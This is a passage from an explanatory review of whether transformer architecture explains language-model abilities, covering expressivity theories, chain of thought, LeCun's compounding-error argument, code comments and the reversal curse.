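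| Sensitivity | hard | easy | none | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | hard | hard | hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The last row gives the score for answering "hard" every time, and the theories' scores look less impressive beside this baseline. C-RASP clearly beats it on networks trained from scratch, and the star-free theory does so at a fixed length. TC⁰ and MPC do worse than the baseline in all three experiments, and every theory does worse than it on pretrained models.

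Predictions of "hard" were much more reliable than predictions of "easy". Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions matched the first experiment, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues explain that an "easy" prediction usually comes from a hand-designed solution, which training may never find, or from a loose upper bound such as TC⁰. The "hard" predictions must also have been helped by the fact that 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard.

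### Why networks fail at parity

Four theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but three of them probably did so for the wrong reason. A limit on expressivity means that no single network of fixed size can handle every length, which doesn't explain why a network would fail on strings of 8 bits. When Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on 65,536 examples of that length, the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% right on a sample of their training examples, where guessing gets about 50%. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each appeared about 256 times in the training data. A table with 256 entries would have solved the task, and these networks had about 3 million weights.

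The obstacle must therefore lie in the search for good weights, as the sensitivity theory suggests. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that also found this obstacle, showing that the loss near a solution for parity oscillates strongly as some of the key weights change. However, Altabaa and colleagues used one training recipe, with the same learning rate and number of steps throughout, and a different recipe might find a solution where theirs didn't.

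Their graph tasks offer a clearer case, because a change in the training setup showed that the architecture could do a task it had failed to learn. The networks had to say whether a list of connections included a particular one, such as v48 → v22. They didn't learn to do this with feedback on the final answer only. When the researchers put the question before the list and gave feedback on every connection, the networks learned the task at every length except 128, where the best run scored 87%.

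Positional encodings also affected results in ways that no theory explains. Relative encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, worked for retrieval. Only a network with no positional encoding both learned to match brackets nested to any depth and generalized to longer strings, and it succeeded in just one of five runs.

### Was C-RASP wrong about retrieval?

C-RASP was the only theory that classed retrieval as hard, yet small transformers learned it. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this mismatch to C-RASP's lack of query-key matching. They prove that, for one family of lookup tasks, the size of a C-RASP program must grow in proportion to 2ᵐ/m, while a single softmax head needs a width proportional to m. For m = 20, that is about 52,000 versus 20, ignoring constant factors.

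Their retrieval experiment is weaker evidence against C-RASP than it looks, though. The strings used only four letters and never repeated a letter immediately, so the final letter had last appeared four places earlier on average, and more than 20 places earlier in only about one string in 2,200. A network that searched only the last 20 positions would pass the test at length 256. The C-RASP prediction concerns networks that can retrieve across any distance, which may still be hard to get.

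C-RASP's predictions have also held up in tests closer to what it was designed for. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) examined regular languages, the patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognize. Transformers stayed accurate on much longer strings than they were trained on when the language had a C-RASP program, but on the other languages their accuracy collapsed soon after strings exceeded the training length.

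### Pretrained models fail differently

At the longest length, the five pretrained models reliably did only two kinds of task: checking whether every bit was a one, and checking whether a connection was in a list. Small transformers had failed at the connection task without extra feedback. The pretrained models failed at majority and retrieval, which networks with a tiny fraction as many weights had learned.

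The architecture's limits can't explain those failures, since much smaller transformers succeeded. The small networks were trained on thousands of examples of a single task, whereas a large model has to learn the ability from general text or work it out from a description and three examples. The majority task, for instance, requires comparing two counts, and the models that Dai and Fan tested tended to miscount items in long lists. Altabaa and colleagues mention tokenization, training data and the effects of learning many tasks at once as possible causes, but their experiment doesn't separate them. None of the five models was at the frontier by late 2026, and a newer one might do better.

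### Left and right in pretrained models

*Born a Transformer - Always a Transformer?* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence about what pretraining changes, because pretrained models clearly violated a prediction it made. It covers ten copying and retrieval tasks and uses a version of C-RASP that can also refer to positions a fixed distance away. In this version, changing one line of a program that retrieves the token to the right of a query makes it retrieve the token to the left. The theory therefore predicts that the two retrieval tasks are equally hard, and that copying a string forwards is as hard as copying it backwards.

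The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits, with 1,500 strings per length. Every model did better on rightward tasks than leftward ones, and better forwards than backwards, at every length and with every prompt. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples and no words such as "right". Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did better on the leftward tasks, but still worse than on the rightward ones.

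The theory's other predictions for pretrained models were no more accurate. It predicts that when the query occurs several times, retrieving the token beside its first occurrence is easier to learn than retrieving the one beside its last, but the models struggled with both. It also predicts that strings with repeated characters are harder to copy than strings without them, but the models copied both almost perfectly up to length 50.

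A pair of attention heads that researchers have found in many language models helps explain the gap between right and left. Suppose a text contains "k7" and later another "k". In an early layer, a previous-token head adds a record to the residual stream at "7" that the token before it was "k". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "k" attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "7", as the prediction. An anti-induction head would instead attend to the earlier "k" itself and copy the record of the token before it.

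The architecture allows both induction heads, which retrieve the token after an earlier match, and anti-induction heads, which retrieve the token before it. Predicting the next token constantly requires the token after a match and seldom the one before, so Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces more and stronger induction heads. When they disabled induction heads by overwriting the activations those heads depend on, the models could hardly copy forwards but still copied backwards. Disabling anti-induction heads had the opposite effect, which shows that each direction depends on its own heads. Their explanation of why pretraining favours induction heads is plausible, but they didn't examine the training data.

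### Copying errors and what fine-tuning repaired

Models that copy 50 characters almost perfectly may still have trouble with longer texts, so Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens in Lorem Ipsum, a fake Latin filler text, with some sentences repeated and the words shuffled. They sorted the tokens in each paragraph into those always followed by the same token and those followed by several different ones. With the Llama models' tokenizer, paragraphs averaged about 40 tokens of the first kind and 32 of the second.

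Almost all the errors began at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different parts of the text. In one example, "magnam" ended the paragraph but had also appeared earlier, before "velit". The model copied correctly through "magnam", then continued with "velit neque" and repeated a whole sentence. An induction head that matches only the current token would make this kind of mistake, because it cannot choose between two earlier matches.

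The same prompts gave perfect copies of passages from new scientific papers, so the models had understood the instruction. The researchers studied only how errors begin, in copies of roughly the right length, and didn't measure how often a user would meet one. They point out that programs and databases are full of meaningless identifiers, which are closer to Lorem Ipsum than to prose. The Llama models were almost perfect when asked to list software changes in the original order, but did worse in reverse order. The Qwen models got no more than 10% right even with five changes.

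To find out which weaknesses came from pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task separately. They trained on strings of up to 100 characters and tested on strings of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. The model was perfect on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program, including retrieval beside the first occurrence, on which the pretrained models had done poorly. Accuracy fell on the longer strings in the four tasks without such a program, which were retrieval beside the last occurrence and copying with repeated characters, each in both directions.

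C-RASP thus correctly predicted a fine-tuned model's results on all ten tasks, after predicting those of pretrained models poorly. The retrieval test was also stricter than Altabaa and colleagues' test, because the query occurred only in the first half of the long strings, so a search of the last 20 positions would have found nothing.

The paper concludes that pretraining doesn't overcome the architecture's fundamental limits on length generalization. The evidence supports this well for the one model the researchers fine-tuned, but that model was small and used an old type of positional encoding. The limit also applies only beyond the lengths seen in training, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it may hardly matter for a model trained on very long texts.

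### How writing out steps changes the limits

All of these limits apply to a single forward pass, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought uses many. To find the parity of 1011, for example, the model can write the parity so far after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each written digit depends only on the previous result and one new bit, however long the string is, which also removes the difficulty for learning.

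The gain in computing power depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if it grows only logarithmically, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers in one standard model, whose heads average over all the best matches, can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can carry out any computation.

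In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer has no tape, so for each step of the machine it writes a token that records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves so far, find the last step at which the machine was in that position, and read the symbol it wrote then.

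*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much performance depends on the written steps. An object can be in one of 60 orientations, and the network must give its final orientation after a series of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, which nobody has proved, no single pass can do better than guessing once the series is long enough.

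Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Filler gives the network more positions but no additional steps in sequence. Networks trained without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The limit on a single pass is therefore real, but a model with a hundred layers might reach it only on much longer sequences.

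He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models the task in words. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter version got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. With filler or no chain, no model scored above 3%. The paper presents these results as confirmation of its theorem, but the theorem can't explain the low scores, because a two-layer network had managed eight rotations in one pass. Without a chain, the Qwen models also did as badly on variants of the task that a single pass can solve at any length. They had probably never learned to do such a task without writing out the steps.

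The same caution applies to the paper's results on ordinary mathematics. When the researchers erased the chain of thought and made reasoning models answer immediately, accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models depend heavily on what they write, but nobody knows how many of the problems they could solve in a single pass if they were trained differently.

Reasoning had an equally clear effect on the tasks of Altabaa and colleagues. GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning solved most of them at the full length of 128, except for brackets, binary addition and a lookup task that combined three positions. At least some of those failures came from the required answer format or from answers that ran out of space.

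A theorem about one forward pass therefore can't show that a reasoning model will fail at a task, which is one weakness of the informal forecasts that language models would never do new mathematics. But the theorems about chains of thought show only what is possible, and a model still has to learn to write a suitable chain. Qwen3 scored at most 7.5% on more than eight rotations even with its full chain. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds are known for how long a chain has to be, and it cites work on mathematical and scientific problems in which longer chains were associated with lower accuracy.

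## Why do explanations drawn from architecture go wrong?

Most people who predicted in 2023 that language models would never do new mathematics were arguing informally, without a theorem. They reasoned that a model that has only learned to predict the next token of human-written text can only repeat and recombine patterns from that text. The solution to a new problem isn't in the text, so they concluded that the model can't find it. The same reasoning seemed to rule out new kinds of program.

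The false premise is that predicting text can only teach a network to repeat patterns. The training task determines what the network outputs and how training scores it, but not how the network computes that output. If a text contains "4,817 + 2,956 =", the next number should be 7,773. Few sums of that size appear often enough to memorize, so a network that predicts them reliably has to learn some way of adding.

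The forecasters also assumed that training would continue to be mostly imitation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning on checkable problems. These gains count against the forecast even if text prediction alone would never have produced them, because the forecast was about language models in general, and "never" includes training methods that developers had not yet tried.

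By late 2026 the forecast is clearly false. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

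Models still do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But people who reasoned from next-token prediction had expected models to fail at mathematics and programming, which are now their strongest areas.

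### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta and New York University, put a similar forecast into a formula. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, wrote that autoregressive language models, which produce one token after another, "are doomed". Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

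P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun wrote that only a major redesign could fix this. He listed help with writing code among the things such models are good for, and reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they are not good for.

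Now suppose that the model corrects 99% of its errors. Only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the tokens then introduce an error that survives, so the chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The chance still falls with length, to about 37% at 10,000 tokens, but answers can be a hundred times longer before they become equally unreliable.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the language model can't recover from them. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the text can leave the right track and return to it. To illustrate with made-up rates, if each step has a 1% chance of leaving the track and, once off it, a 10% chance of returning, a long text will be on track about 0.10/(0.01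 + 0.10) = 91% of the time. That figure doesn't fall as the text gets longer. Miranda doesn't report any results from the comparison.

Here e is the probability that a token takes the text outside every possible correct answer, so that no later token can bring it back. A slip that the model can still correct, as in "the total is 41, no, 42", therefore doesn't count towards e. An error rate of 1% is believable for slips but much less so for errors beyond repair. The argument is convincing largely because readers can easily imagine how often a model slips, and then treat every slip as beyond repair.

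If e covers only fatal errors, the formula doesn't even need independence. Let eₜ be the probability that token t is fatal, given that none of the tokens before it was. Then for any model whatsoever,

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ).

LeCun's version follows if all of these probabilities are equal, which is a claim about a model's behavior rather than its design. Suppose that the model chooses its approach in the first 100 tokens, each of which has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, and that later tokens carry almost no risk. The answer is then correct about 37% of the time, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000.

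Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, also think that the risk is unequal. They divide the tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that the surrounding text makes easy to predict:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If each of these key tokens carried a 1% risk of error and the rest carried none, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But if the share of key tokens stays fixed, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text, or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it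 does, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the parts of their formula together on one benchmark.

LeCun was less absolute in person than on the slides. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts an interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself. According to notes on an earlier lecture, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), LeCun also allowed that a planner or a chain of thought could solve the problem. With these qualifications, the argument is much more reasonable and applies to models that write straight through to an answer without checking anything.

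The stronger version still appears in the research literature. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls the inability to roll back an early error a structural weakness of these models. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, but a model can write that the last line was wrong and continue from a corrected one, which is all that a correct final answer requires.

### How errors build up in practice

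In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors accumulate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. When models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs, although it almost never got the first turn wrong.

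The errors weren't independent, and these models did worse than the formula predicted. Accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers wrote false totals into the earlier turns, and the more false totals they included, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They had expected this because a network trained to continue text in the most likely way should continue a text full of errors with more errors. Open models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same problem, even though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes.

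When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, so some of the benefit may come from removing earlier text.

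The same researchers then asked for many additions in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle more than six, which supports the argument from the limits of a single forward pass. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If GPT-5's failures were spread evenly, about one step in 10,000 would contain an error that made the answer wrong. That is close to the rate in the example with 99% repair, although the experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-5's accuracy came from repairing errors and how much from avoiding them.

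Sinha and colleagues also draw a more hopeful conclusion from LeCun's formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. So even if all the assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on length, and every tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks about ten times as long. To conclude that the models are doomed, LeCun needed a separate reason why the error rate couldn't keep falling.

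Adding up numbers is a toy task, and the researchers note that a model could do the additions in parallel, without a long chain of dependent steps. METR tests models on more realistic work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks because the older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from that update.

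A week's programming usually takes far more than 10,000 tokens of code and reasoning. If each token had a 1% chance of being a fatal error, the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without one would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴. The models succeed about half the time, so the typical rate of fatal errors must be far lower.

Time horizons are a rough measure, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute ones. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. METR also lets models use tools, so they can run a program and see that it fails. Some of the repair then starts with information from outside the network, which fits Miranda's suggestion that the useful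 comparison is between models with and without something to check their work. LeCun had also included using tools in his list of things the models were not good for.

### The redescription fallacy

Some critics say that a language model can't reason because it is only doing statistics, multiplying matrices, or predicting the next word. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because a low-level description of the system doesn't mention it. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony, because it is only hammers striking strings, and that a brain can't think, because it is only neurons firing.

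The low-level descriptions are all true, but Millière and Buckner argue that concluding a model lacks an ability requires further evidence that a system of this kind can't implement it, however its parts are organized. They add that a network's architecture, training objective, size and training data often can't settle such questions, and that researchers need to examine what trained models do and how they do it.

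The best reply is that a description of the mechanism sometimes does supply that evidence. Anyone who knows that a piano's hammers strike the strings and fall back can work out, without listening to every piano, that a pianist can't make a note grow louder after striking it. Theorems about the limits of one forward pass work the same way. LeCun's slides are right that these models perform a constant number of computational steps for each token. But it was a mistake to conclude from this that they don't really reason, since a model can also write out its steps.

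People who argue from the training objective can also say that they never meant to prove anything impossible. Training rewards some habits more than others, and we can form expectations about a model by knowing which ones. Sinha and colleagues had a reason to expect, before they tested it, that a model's errors would lead to more errors, and they were right about models that answer directly. The accusation of fallacy doesn't apply to such arguments, because they are about what is likely. But these arguments can't show that a model will never do something, and their conclusions have to be revised when somebody changes the training, as happened here with models that reason.

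Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that a model has the ability in question either. A model may be unable to plan even if the argument that it can't is a bad one.

### Do comments help a model write code?

Architecture can also mislead people who make positive claims about models. Programs often contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, and many programmers complain that language models write too many of them. In the discussion that auraham started on Hacker News, energy123 defended the comments because of "the way causal transformers and positional encoding works". On this account, the model uses comments as a disposable scratchpad, writing down reasoning just before the code that needs it, where attention can easily find it, and ignoring it later. energy123 concluded that people who dislike comments should strip them out afterwards rather than tell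 the model to leave them out.

minikomi replied with a comment built the same way, possibly as a parody, which gave the same two features as the reason why fewer comments produce better code. Comments, on this account, compete with the code for attention, pull the model towards explaining instead of programming, and make the text less like the real programs it learned from. libraryofbabel called energy123's version a "plausible-sounding just-so story", and energy123 agreed that it was an untested hypothesis.

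The architecture is consistent with both explanations. Causal attention lets later code draw on an earlier comment, but it also lets the comment take attention away from something more useful. A positional encoding that favours nearby tokens would strengthen whichever effect the comment has. Which effect it has depends on what the comment contains and what the heads have learned to do with it. To settle this, both commenters made a claim about what "the model has learned", but they offered no evidence.

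An open-weight model would make it possible to test them. The experimenter needs a model that comments a lot, a large set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and the model's normal pass rate for comparison. The experiment then changes one thing at a time:

- **Block the comments.** The sampling code gives zero probability to any token that would start a comment. This avoids changing the prompt, but the model may move its explanations elsewhere, for instance into long variable names.
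- **Replace them with filler.** Whenever the model finishes a comment, the program swaps it for neutral text with the same number of tokens, such as a copyright notice, and the model carries on from there. The length stays the same but the content is gone.
- **Cut attention to them.** The comments stay in the text, but the program sets the attention weights from all later tokens to the comments to zero. The cut has to include the line break after each comment, because that position can store a summary of it. Cutting attention to the filler as well would show whether the cut itself does any damage.

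The explanations predict different results for the code:

| What the comments do | Comments blocked | Replaced with filler | Attention cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store useful reasoning | worse | worse | worse |
| Give the network more positions to compute with | worse | no change | worse |
| Distract the model | better | little change | better |
| Nothing; they are a habit from training | no change | no change | no change |

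The test needs a lot of tasks. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model normally passes 60% of them and losing its comments would change this by 4 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level requires 16p(1 − p)/d² tasks per condition, where p is the pass rate and d the change. That gives 16 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.04² = 2,400 tasks. They have to be independent, so running 240 tasks ten times each wouldn't be enough. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces the number needed, to about 500 if the result changed on only one task in ten.

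### What happened when researchers removed comments

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran something close to two of the three conditions in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, using 1,055 Python programming problems. They prompted 14 models to write no comments. Four did significantly worse, and none did significantly better. The biggest losses were 14.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, and 13.6 for GPT-5.4 Nano, both of which normally commented heavily. Two other heavy commenters showed no significant change, but they also kept writing a fair number of comments despite the instruction.

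This counts against minikomi's claim that fewer comments improve code, and fits energy123's account for some models. But an instruction is a less precise test than blocking tokens. This one also banned any other explanatory text, so some models may have lost reasoning outside their comments. Gemma's score also fell when the prompt asked for more comments, by 11.5 points, so adding any instruction about comments may cause some of the drop.

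The researchers also took comments that stronger models had written at the top of their solutions and put them at the start of four weaker models' answers. When the stronger model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's pass rate by an average of 17.2 points. Changing one key step in the comments, while keeping their length and tone, removed the gain. For example, Qwen3-8B solved 54% of one set of problems unaided, 71% with the correct comments and 48% with the altered ones. Comments about a different problem lowered the pass rate by an average of 20.8 points, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9.

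So models can use what a comment says, and extra tokens alone don't help. However, the random text did harm, so it wasn't neutral filler, and it replaced another model's comments, not the model's own. The gain also came from giving a weak model part of a better model's solution. When the weaker models wrote their own comments, only one improved significantly, by 4.4 points, about a quarter of its gain from outside comments. Pan and colleagues didn't try cutting attention.

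Training can turn the scratchpad idea into a working method. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) describes a model that can stop to reason at any point while writing code. It tends to stop where the next token is hard to predict, and it uses fewer tokens in total than models that do all their reasoning beforehand. When Pan and colleagues tried to get similar behaviour from other models by prompting alone, GPT-5.4 Nano gained 5.2 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 13.9.

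None of this explains why models write so many comments. Post-training may have rewarded them. If raters prefer commented code, training will produce comments whether or not they help the model program. The differences between models support this. Comments made up 0.1% of the output tokens of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both solved about 81% of the problems. Both also reason before they answer, so a greater need for a scratchpad probably doesn't explain the gap.

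A rewarded habit could still become useful, because a model that always wrote a plan above its code during training may learn to rely on the plan and do badly without it. This would fit Gemma's results as well as energy123's account does. To tell the two explanations apart, someone could post-train two copies of the same base model, reward comments in only one, and then block comments in both. Blocking should hurt both copies wherever they would have written a comment if comments help because of how transformers work, but mainly the rewarded copy if the dependence comes from the reward.

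## Does behaviour come from the architecture or from the training?

Researchers keep the architecture and change the weights, or keep the data and the task and change the architecture, and see which behaviours change. For example, post-training two copies of one base model with different rewards would change the weights but not the architecture.

### Same architecture, different weights

The easiest comparison is between a base model and the assistant built from it. Both must receive the same text, because chat software normally wraps a user's words in markers that a base model may never have seen. If only the assistant refuses a request, the architecture can't be the reason. A behaviour that both models show is harder to interpret, because they share most of their training as well as their architecture. For example, chatbots sometimes answer an altered riddle with the solution to the famous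 original. If the base model also favours the old solution, post-training probably didn't introduce the error, but the many copies of the riddle in the pretraining text are a likelier cause than the transformer architecture. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out existing ones starts from the same comparison.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left most of the weights untrained. The attention and feed-forward weights kept their random starting values, and training adjusted only the embeddings and the output table that produces the logits. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, these networks typically got 100% on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value paired with a marker in a list of up to 30 pairs. A fully trained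 LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time, got 53% on the ten-digit addition.

Random layers this wide compute many things at once, nearly all of them useless. Zhong and Andreas found that training the embeddings steers the inputs into a few directions in which the random weights happen to do the required calculation. A narrow network has fewer such directions. With vectors of 16 numbers, the random layers got 27% of the ten-digit sums right, while a fully trained network of the same width got 68%.

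Networks with random layers do poorly when a task has no short procedure to learn. When the task was to memorize random associations between numbers, a fully trained network learned 81% of them, and one with random layers learned 5%. On simple children's stories, the best random network reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 7% instead of 26%. The random network's stories stayed roughly on topic but wandered, with lines such as "Max were happy that Max learned that sharing is caring."

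A transformer can therefore add even if its layers are never trained. These networks aren't fully random, though, because training set about 400,000 numbers for modular addition alone. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) does without trained embeddings too. It proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer compute a standard smoothing formula, which estimates an unknown value by averaging known examples and giving the nearest ones the most weight. The prompt consists of freely chosen vectors instead of ordinary tokens, so the information about the task is in the prompt rather than the weights.

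Later experiments froze smaller parts of the network. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained everything except the weights that compute queries and keys. The trained network could still look up a value in a list 97% of the time, and on educational web pages it gave the correct next token only about 10% less probability than a standard transformer did. Training can still shape attention in such a network, because the frozen weights compute queries and keys from the residual stream, and the trained parts can learn to write whatever makes those random queries and keys match. Freezing the feed-forward weights instead cut the share of random associations that the network could memorize from 100% to 19%, though it also halved the number of trainable weights.

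*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from Google's Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random layers of the same width. Gemma's layers gave better results on copying, addition and a cellular automaton, a grid of bits that changes by a fixed rule. On the automaton, the training loss with random layers was still at chance level after 50,000 steps. Google had trained Gemma's layers for different purposes, so pretraining must have given them something generally useful that the random layers lack.

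### Same data, different architecture

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) instead varied the architecture and kept the training data the same. They trained 18 small models: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size summary that they update as they process text. All 18 models used the same tokenizer and learned from about 2 billion tokens of the same web text. The researchers saved each model 73 times during training, and added existing transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters to the comparison.

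They then measured the probability that each saved model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, and tried to predict it from three simple quantities. One was the word's overall frequency. Another was its 5-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the preceding four words in a large collection of text. The last was semantic similarity, or how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. For each saved model they fitted the equation

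log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ log(frequency) + b₂ log(5-gram probability) + b₃ (similarity).

In every architecture, b₁ rose steeply at the start of training, so the models began by favouring common words. It then fell while b₂ rose, as the models took more of the preceding words into account, before both levelled off. Similarity mattered from early in training onward. The three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. From the 80th training step on, the 18 models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

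The 98% figure comes from early in training, when a model does little more than favour common words. The fit then gets worse, and in the largest transformers it falls to little more than half around when they start to outperform small models on benchmarks. The equation is therefore weakest at explaining the abilities that interest people most. Michaelov and colleagues also note that their Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 and 169 million parameters and little training, and that larger ones might develop differently.

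They suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive cause of the phases. That is plausible, but the comparison can't test it because every model in the study had this task. The averages could also hide large differences on particular tasks. Dong and colleagues built a transformer variant that replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions, which didn't depend on the text. It added ten-digit numbers perfectly but looked up values in a list with 11% accuracy, compared with 100% for a standard transformer.

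Hybrid models such as Kimi K3 combine attention with layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. A model with only fixed-size summaries can't copy a random text that is long enough, because the summary can't hold all of it. However, a random token from Llama's vocabulary contains about 17 bits of information, so a summary of a million 16-bit numbers could in principle hold about 940,000 such tokens. A trained network might fail on much shorter texts, so this limit alone doesn't show how many attention layers a hybrid needs for prompts of ordinary length.

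### The reversal curse

One well-known failure seems to depend on the design. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model never gave the right name for a description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

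GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure is in retrieving it in reverse from their weights.

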